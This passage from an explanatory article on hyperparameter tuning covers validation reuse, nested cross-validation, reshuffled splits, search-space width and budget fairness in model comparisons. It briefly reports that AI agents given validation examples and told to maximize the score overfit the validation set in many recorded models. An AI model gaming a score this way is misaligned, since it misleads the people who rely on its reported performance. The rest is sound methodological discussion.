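This feedback also limits how many different models the validation set could have led the agent to, which makes it possible to guarantee a margin of error. With 50 submissions, at most about 14 million different sequences of answers can lead to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, a margin that covers all 14 million possible models at once is 4.7 points, only about twice the 2.4 points for a single model. A sharper calculation for classification reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, which is still wider than many published differences between models.

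The guarantee assumes the agent sees nothing else. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score no matter what, 38 of 102 recorded models scored over 10% better on the validation set than on unseen data.

### Nested cross-validation

When data are scarce, setting aside a test set leaves less for training. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The researcher divides them into, say, five parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, then averages the scores over all five choices. If she tunes on this average and then reports it, the result is optimistic because she chose the configuration using the same scores. To avoid this, she can use nested cross-validation. She sets one part aside, runs the whole search by cross-validation on the other four, tests the best configuration on the part she set aside, and repeats this for each part.

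Nested cross-validation with K outer and L inner parts takes K × L training runs per configuration, according to *RobustModelMaker* (2026). With five of each and 100 configurations, that is 2,500 runs, compared with 500 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Each outer round may pick different hyperparameters, so the result estimates the performance of the tuning procedure, as Wainer and Cawley (2018) point out in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. This suits adaptive tuners because each outer round repeats the entire search, but the five searches are not independent, since any two of them share three quarters of their data.

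Wainer and Cawley compared nested and ordinary cross-validation for choosing among 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation, which takes less computation, usually led to an algorithm that was equally good for practical purposes, because it overestimates every algorithm's performance by a similar amount, which preserves their ranking. Wainer and Cawley limit this conclusion to algorithms with few hyperparameters. *RobustModelMaker* cites evidence that the overestimation is most severe with a few hundred examples and grows with the search space. In those results, nested cross-validation removed the overestimation, but its estimates varied more.

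### Reshuffled splits

Most tuning software scores every configuration on the same split. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, instead drew a new training-validation split for each configuration. Two random validation sets that each contain 20% of the data share only about a fifth of their examples, so the covariance between two configurations' errors falls to about a fifth of its value under a shared split.

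Reshuffling the validation split for each configuration turns some of the harmless error that all configurations share into errors specific to each one, which can change the winner. But with a fixed split, a mediocre region that happens to suit the validation set can beat every configuration in a better region. Reshuffling makes luck vary between configurations, so a good region with many trials will probably contain a lucky one. Nagler and colleagues showed by theory and simulation that reshuffling helps when the best configurations are only slightly better than the rest and errors are weakly correlated. It hurts when errors are strongly correlated, because a fixed split then shifts all the scores together and preserves their order.

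The group tested this on two-class tabular datasets with 500 to 5,000 examples for training and validation, using random searches of 500 configurations. It measured performance mainly by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A single reshuffled split did about as well on test data as five-fold cross-validation and required one training run per configuration instead of five. Reshuffling also helped HEBO and SMAC3, and their lead over random search narrowed. It made little difference to five-fold cross-validation, which uses every example for validation once with or without reshuffling.

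Reshuffling makes the selected configuration's validation score less trustworthy, even when it improves the choice. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis of single splits scored by ROC AUC, which ranges from 0 to 1, reshuffling made this score overstate performance by about 0.055 more, while the selected configuration came about 0.006 closer to the best one tried. A researcher who reshuffles therefore still needs a separate test set. For log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily, Nagler and colleagues found that reshuffling usually made the results worse when data were scarce.

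## Search spaces, budgets and the fairness of a comparison

A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the configuration a search picked. The search's chance of finding a good configuration depends on the values the researcher allowed and the number of trials she ran, and both can differ greatly between two model families.

### How the width of a range changes the score distribution

Scores from a random search are i.i.d. draws from a distribution F that depends on both the model family and its search distribution. Suppose a model trains well only if its learning rate lies in a band half a decade wide, such as 0.001 to 0.0032 (a decade is a factor of ten). One researcher draws the learning rate from 0.000001 to 1, a range of six decades, and another from 0.0001 to 0.01, a range of two. Both draw it log-uniformly, so every decade has the same probability. Each trial hits the band with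 probability 1/12 in the first search and 1/4 in the second.

| Search range | Chance of a hit per trial | Trials for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance of a hit within 11 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hyperparameter, six decades | 1/12 | 35 | 62% |
| One hyperparameter, two decades | 1/4 | 11 | 96% |
| Two hyperparameters, six decades each | 1/144 | 430 | 7% |
| Two hyperparameters, two decades each | 1/16 | 47 | 51% |

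The model and its best possible score are the same in both searches, but the wide range needs three times as many trials. If a second hyperparameter has an equally narrow band, the wide ranges need nine times as many.

About a third of the trials in the wide search fall in the narrow range, so thirty wide trials include about ten random trials of the narrow range. A researcher can therefore draw both tuning curves from one wide search, provided she did not choose the narrow range by looking at the scores.

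A narrow range may also leave out the good values altogether. Suppose the second researcher is only 80% sure that her two decades contain the band. With ten trials, she finds a good learning rate 75% of the time, against 58% for the wide range. With 19 or more trials, the wide range is more likely to find one. Ariafar, Gilmer and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Predicting the utility of search spaces for black-box optimization* that larger budgets tend to favour broader search spaces.

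### Opposite conclusions from the same experiment

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed how the choice of search space can reverse a published result. They repeated a well-known 2017 comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training, using a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all parameters, with or without momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Adam rescales the step separately for each parameter.

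When the group ran a grid search over the learning rate and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, SGD and momentum reached higher test accuracy than Adam. When the group also tuned ε, a constant that Adam adds to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, all the optimizers performed about equally well. Confidence intervals did not show that the result depended on the search space, because they measure the uncertainty within one search space.

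Adam divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size plus ε. If ε is far larger than that measure, Adam divides every parameter's step by nearly the same number and behaves much like momentum with a rescaled learning rate. ε is usually 10^−8, but in a later experiment the group settled on a range from 10^10 to 10^12. Adam probably caught up with the other optimizers because the larger search space included settings that make it behave almost like momentum.

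### A defence, and the choices it leaves open

Cooper's group imagines a demon who wants to mislead a researcher. He may run any search he likes, with any allowed search distribution and any seed, and he may delete records before she sees them. Write Bp for "the researcher concludes p" and ◊ₜ for "the demon can bring this about for certain within an expected time t". A way of drawing conclusions is safe up to time t if:

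not (◊ₜ Bp and ◊ₜ B(not p))

A sceptical researcher can always meet this condition. She concludes p only if an ordinary researcher would conclude p from the same records and the demon could not have led the ordinary researcher to "not p". Suppose the demon could lead the sceptic to either conclusion. Then he could lead the ordinary researcher to "not p", because the sceptic concludes "not p" only when the ordinary researcher would too. But in that case the sceptic would never conclude p, which contradicts the assumption.

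Nobody can check everything a demon might do, so Cooper and colleagues also give a version for random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if all R groups support it. She may split them this way because the trials are interchangeable. The guarantee needs a limit on how much the allowed search distributions can differ: none may give any set of configurations more than e^γ times the probability that another gives it. The number of groups must then satisfy:

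R ≥ sqrt(t × e^(γK) / K)

The number of groups grows with the square root of the demon's budget but exponentially with K. Suppose the demon can run 10,000 trials and each group has ten. If the distributions differ by a factor of at most 1.1, the researcher needs 510 trials. If they can differ by a factor of two, the researcher needs about 10,100, which is more than the demon can run.

The condition on the distributions also excludes the most common disagreement, which is over what space to search. The two-decade learning-rate range gives no probability to two thirds of the six-decade range, so no finite γ covers both. Nor does any finite γ cover both tuning ε and leaving it at its default. The theorem therefore covers different weightings of an agreed space, but not different choices of space, which is what reversed the conclusion in the group's own example.

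In practice the group used a looser rule. It collected 200 random-search logs for each optimizer, drew 11 logs at random 10,000 times, and took a majority vote each time. About 79% of the votes went against the claim that SGD beats Adam, and 83% went against the claim that momentum beats Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would reject both claims, one who requires 80% would reject only the claim about momentum, and one who requires 90% would conclude nothing. The theorem does not cover this rule, and redrawing the same logs adds no evidence.

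The result also depended on the range for ε, which the group had chosen in a preliminary search by moving it upwards until Adam's performance began to degrade. The group recommends that other researchers do the same and state how they chose their ranges. This advice is easier to follow than the theorem, and readers can check whether a paper followed it by looking for scores that fall towards both ends of each range.

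### Treating the range as part of the method

Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, address the problem by defining an optimizer as a pair, an update rule and a probability distribution over its hyperparameters. Adam's inventors, for example, wrote only that two of its hyperparameters lie between 0 and 1 and should be close to 1. One could turn this into a distribution by setting each to 1 − 10^c, with c drawn uniformly between −10 and −1, which gives values from 0.9 upwards.

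Under this definition, a comparison ranks pairs of an optimizer and a hyperparameter distribution, so Adam with one distribution and Adam with a wider one are different competitors. The distribution must be the same for every dataset. Sivaprasad's group criticises earlier optimizer studies for choosing a new search space for each dataset, because this uses knowledge that an ordinary user would lack.

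Sivaprasad and colleagues ran a large random search for each optimizer on nine tasks and estimated the best result to expect at each budget, using the tuning-curve formula from 2019. Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice, even at large budgets, although tuning more hyperparameters became more useful as the budget grew. They chose random search over Bayesian optimization because a Bayesian optimizer has its own settings, which could bias the comparison, and because the formula assumes independent trials, which Bayesian optimization does not produce.

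They also go too far in describing their protocol as free of arbitrary human choices. No designer had published a distribution for SGD or Adam, so the group had to estimate the distributions in a separate calibration step. The definition makes the range explicit and keeps it fixed across tasks, but someone still has to choose it.

### Models that researchers already know well

Dodge and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a popular model usually has better-informed hyperparameter ranges than a new one, and that it is often impossible to measure how much past experience went into narrowing them. They doubted that any simple rule could make a comparison between the two models fair.

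In the learning-rate example, suppose the researcher searches the two-decade range for the established model and the six-decade range for the new one. Both models have a band of good learning rates half a decade wide and reach the same best score. With 11 trials each, the researcher finds a good setting 96% of the time for the established model and 62% of the time for the new one, so giving both models the same number of trials does not make the comparison fair.

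Under Sivaprasad's definition, the narrower range is a merit of the established model. This is right for a practitioner, who will get the range along with the model, but wrong for a researcher who wants to know whether the new design would perform better if people understood it equally well. Cooper's theorem doesn't help either, because the two ranges cover different values.

Omi and colleagues tested how much knowledge from earlier tuning helps in new environments. From their large tuning study of offline reinforcement learning, they took the best tenth of the trials in each environment and set each numerical hyperparameter to the median value among them. They tested these defaults with six algorithms on 25 environments that they had not used to choose the defaults. They scaled the scores so that 0 matched a random policy and 1 matched the policy that had generated the data.

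| Configuration | Average of the middle half of scores |
|---|---|
| Defaults of an existing software library | 0.47 |
| Medians from other environments | 0.70 |
| Full tuning on the environment itself | 0.93 |

Knowledge from other environments recovered half of the gain from full tuning without any trials on the new environment. An algorithm with no such history starts without this advantage. A researcher can narrow the gap by running a pilot search for the new algorithm on other datasets, using the results to choose its search ranges, and reporting how much compute the pilot used.

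### Choosing a search space from data

Ariafar and colleagues give a way to choose between search spaces without searching each of them. They judge a space by the expected best result of b independent random draws from it, which is the value of its tuning curve at budget b. To predict this, they first fit a Gaussian process to some trials from a broad space. They then draw b configurations from a candidate space, sample their scores jointly from the model, and record how much the best one improves on the best score so far. The average improvement over many such draws is the predicted value of the candidate space.

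The prediction can also show whether a hyperparameter is worth tuning. With unlimited trials, tuning it can never do worse than fixing it, but with a small budget fixing it may be better. Ariafar's group gives the example of two activation functions, the non-linear functions inside a neural network. Even if the best trial used the first, the second might have done as well with the remaining hyperparameters tuned for it. To choose between them for a given budget, one can compare the predictions for two search spaces, each with one of the functions fixed.

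Omi's group found that the most influential hyperparameter is often not the obvious one. The learning rate mattered most for every algorithm on Atari video games. In continuous control, which covers tasks such as moving a robot's joints, the most influential hyperparameter was the weight on future rewards for one algorithm and the width of the network for another. Tuning only the learning rates would have put those two algorithms at a disadvantage.

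### Trials, compute and time on the clock

Researchers measure budgets in three ways. The simplest is the number of trials, the n in F(y)^n, but giving each model the same number of trials favours slow models. Compute is the total work of all machines, for example in GPU-hours. Wall-clock time is the time that passes while the search runs. Forty one-hour trials on ten machines take 40 machine-hours of compute and four hours of wall-clock time.

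Dodge and colleagues converted the number of trials to time by multiplying it by the model's average training time. This only rescales the horizontal axis, so the trials remain independent. But a search that stops after a fixed time is a different procedure, because the number of trials it completes depends on which configurations it draws.

Suppose half of all configurations train in one hour and score 70, and the other half take three hours and score 80. The average training time is two hours, so a two-hour budget converts to one trial, with a 50% chance of scoring 80. The true chance is zero, because no three-hour run can finish in two hours. A six-hour budget converts to three trials and an 87.5% chance. The true chance on one machine is 93.75%, because a search that draws three quick configurations still has three hours left, enough to finish a slow one on the fourth draw.

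Sivaprasad's group counted trials for this reason, then confirmed that its conclusions also held with time as the budget. To plot a curve against hours, a researcher can record each trial's score and duration as a pair. The pairs are i.i.d. even though score and duration may be related. She can simulate a timed search by drawing pairs until the hours run out and taking the best score among the trials that finished, then average that score over many simulations. Near the end of the data, the result has the same weakness as the plug-in estimator.

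A researcher who lets the last trial finish keeps slow configurations in the sample, but her search then overruns its budget.

### A sixty-second budget that lasted two minutes

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, show how large such overruns can be. They audited Orcetra, their own program for choosing and tuning models automatically (AutoML), which relies mostly on random search. They had compared it with FLAML and AutoGluon, two established AutoML programs, on 513 tabular datasets, with 60 seconds allowed for each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

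Orcetra checked the time before starting each model but never stopped one that was already running. Its median time per dataset was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon, and its longest run took over 22 minutes. It also chose its final model by test score, while FLAML and AutoGluon used only training data.

A sixty-second budget also allows less compute on a busy machine than on an idle one. Zhang and Zhao later reran the 131 regression datasets to test a new feature, and Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, although its scores were unchanged on 117 of the datasets. The machine was under a heavier load during the rerun, so FLAML and AutoGluon, which keep closer to their time limits, completed less computation in the same time and scored worse.

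In a corrected rerun on 143 datasets, the two authors chose the winner on a validation set, stopped the search from outside the program, and gave each program an equal share of the processor. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. It beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62, a difference consistent with chance, and the result against AutoGluon was similar.

Zhang and Zhao attribute 4.8 points of the fall to selection on the test set and most of the rest to unequal compute. The first figure is well supported, because they scored the same searches under both rules on 104 datasets. The second is less certain because it is a remainder, and several other things changed at the same time. It also fits poorly with an earlier test at 30 seconds, in which Orcetra and FLAML took almost the same median time and Orcetra still won 78.4% of the datasets. Zhang and Zhao describe the corrected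 run as still in progress, so the percentages may change. The overrun is certain, and a column of measured times would have revealed it.

### When the budgets are unequal

Published comparisons often give the models different budgets. Dodge and colleagues explain that if the model with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more would not change the result, because its best score can only rise. If the model with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the model, the budget or both. Their example is a language model that other researchers had tuned with 1,500 rounds of Bayesian optimization. A researcher who compares a new model with it after a much smaller search can draw a conclusion only if the new model wins.

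A win with the smaller budget can still be luck. If two model families have the same score distribution and receive 20 and 60 trials, the one with 20 finds the higher score a quarter of the time. The rule is based only on the number of trials, so it doesn't apply if the winner had better-informed search ranges. It holds for validation scores but not always for test scores, which further tuning sometimes lowers.

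With random search, a researcher can often settle the ambiguous case without training more models. She uses the 60 trials of one family to estimate its expected best score after 20 trials, then compares this with the other family's estimate at 20. She can't do this with the 1,500 rounds of Bayesian optimization, because those trials are not i.i.d.

### Budgets and rankings in 160,000 training runs

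Omi's group examined the effect of budgets on rankings at a much larger scale, training 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets in nearly a million GPU-hours. To see what tuning had changed, it also ran the original code of five algorithms with the settings their inventors recommended. On the 49 datasets common to both sets of runs, IQL ranked below BCQ with the recommended settings and above it after tuning. Behaviour cloning, which copies the actions in the data, had often come near the bottom of earlier leaderboards. After tuning, it finished near the middle in continuous control, and a version trained only on the better recordings came first on Atari.

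The group measured how quickly smaller budgets approach the results of the full search of about 200 trials.

| Tasks | Best score | Ranking of the algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous control | Most of the gain came within 25 to 50 trials | Approached the final order more slowly |
| Atari games | Kept improving throughout the search | Came close to the final order within 10 to 25 trials |

Omi and colleagues used both random search and TPE, but they state neither how many trials came from each nor how they computed the curves behind this table, so it is unclear how far the curves apply to other searches. If they followed each search in its actual order, the curves describe their mixture of tuners, with one search per algorithm and dataset. If they drew random subsets of the 200 trials, some configurations that TPE found late would count as early ones, and the figure of 25 to 50 trials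 would be too optimistic. Agreement with the final ranking reaches 100% at 200 trials by definition, so it can't show whether the ranking would change again at 400.

The group found that scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, but this result also depends on the search spaces. Most of the learning-rate ranges spanned a factor of 1,000. Wider ranges would have added poor configurations and so increased the variation across configurations, without changing the variation across seeds. The 92% figure therefore applies to these algorithms in these spaces, but it supports the group's advice that extra seeds cannot make up for a search that tried too few configurations.

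The group checked whether its ranges were too narrow. If the best settings lay outside a range, good trials would cluster near its edge. For the typical algorithm, the best tenth of trials had a hyperparameter near an edge only 0.1 percentage points more often than all trials did. The largest difference was 4.8 points, for CQL, whose ranges may have been slightly too narrow.

The choice of datasets can also change a ranking. The group drew 2,000 random subsets of ten continuous-control datasets each, about as many datasets as some published evaluations use. In a quarter of the subsets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of the group's measures. With 20 datasets per subset, this happened in 15% of them.

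### What a fair report states

Dodge and colleagues published a reporting checklist in 2019, and none of the fifty EMNLP 2018 papers they surveyed reported every item on it. The last column below is based only on these papers, so it describes the practice that the checklist was meant to change. The survey did not cover failed trials.

| What to state | Why a reader needs it | Share of the 2018 papers |
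|---|---|---|
| The search space, with the scale of each range and the reason for choosing it | To repeat the search and see whether one family had better-informed ranges | 8% gave the bounds |
| The sampler, its settings, and any change to the space during the search | To know whether the scores are i.i.d. | 14% |
| The number of trials, including pilot searches | To compare families at equal budgets | 10% |
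| Trials that crashed, ran out of time or were stopped early | To count them as poor scores instead of leaving them out | – |
| The measured cost of the trials and the hardware | To convert trials into time and detect overruns | 14% gave the running time, 18% the hardware |
| Every score, with its configuration and duration | To compute curves and confidence bands at any budget up to the number of trials | 10% described the distribution of scores |

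The full set of scores is the most useful item to report, and reporting it takes almost no extra work because the researcher has already trained the models. For a random search, a file with one row per trial lets a reader redo the whole analysis. For an adaptive search, the file also has to give the order of the trials and each trial's run and tuner. Omi's group has released the hyperparameters and score of every policy it trained, so other researchers could recompute the budget curves if those records identify which trials came from TPE.
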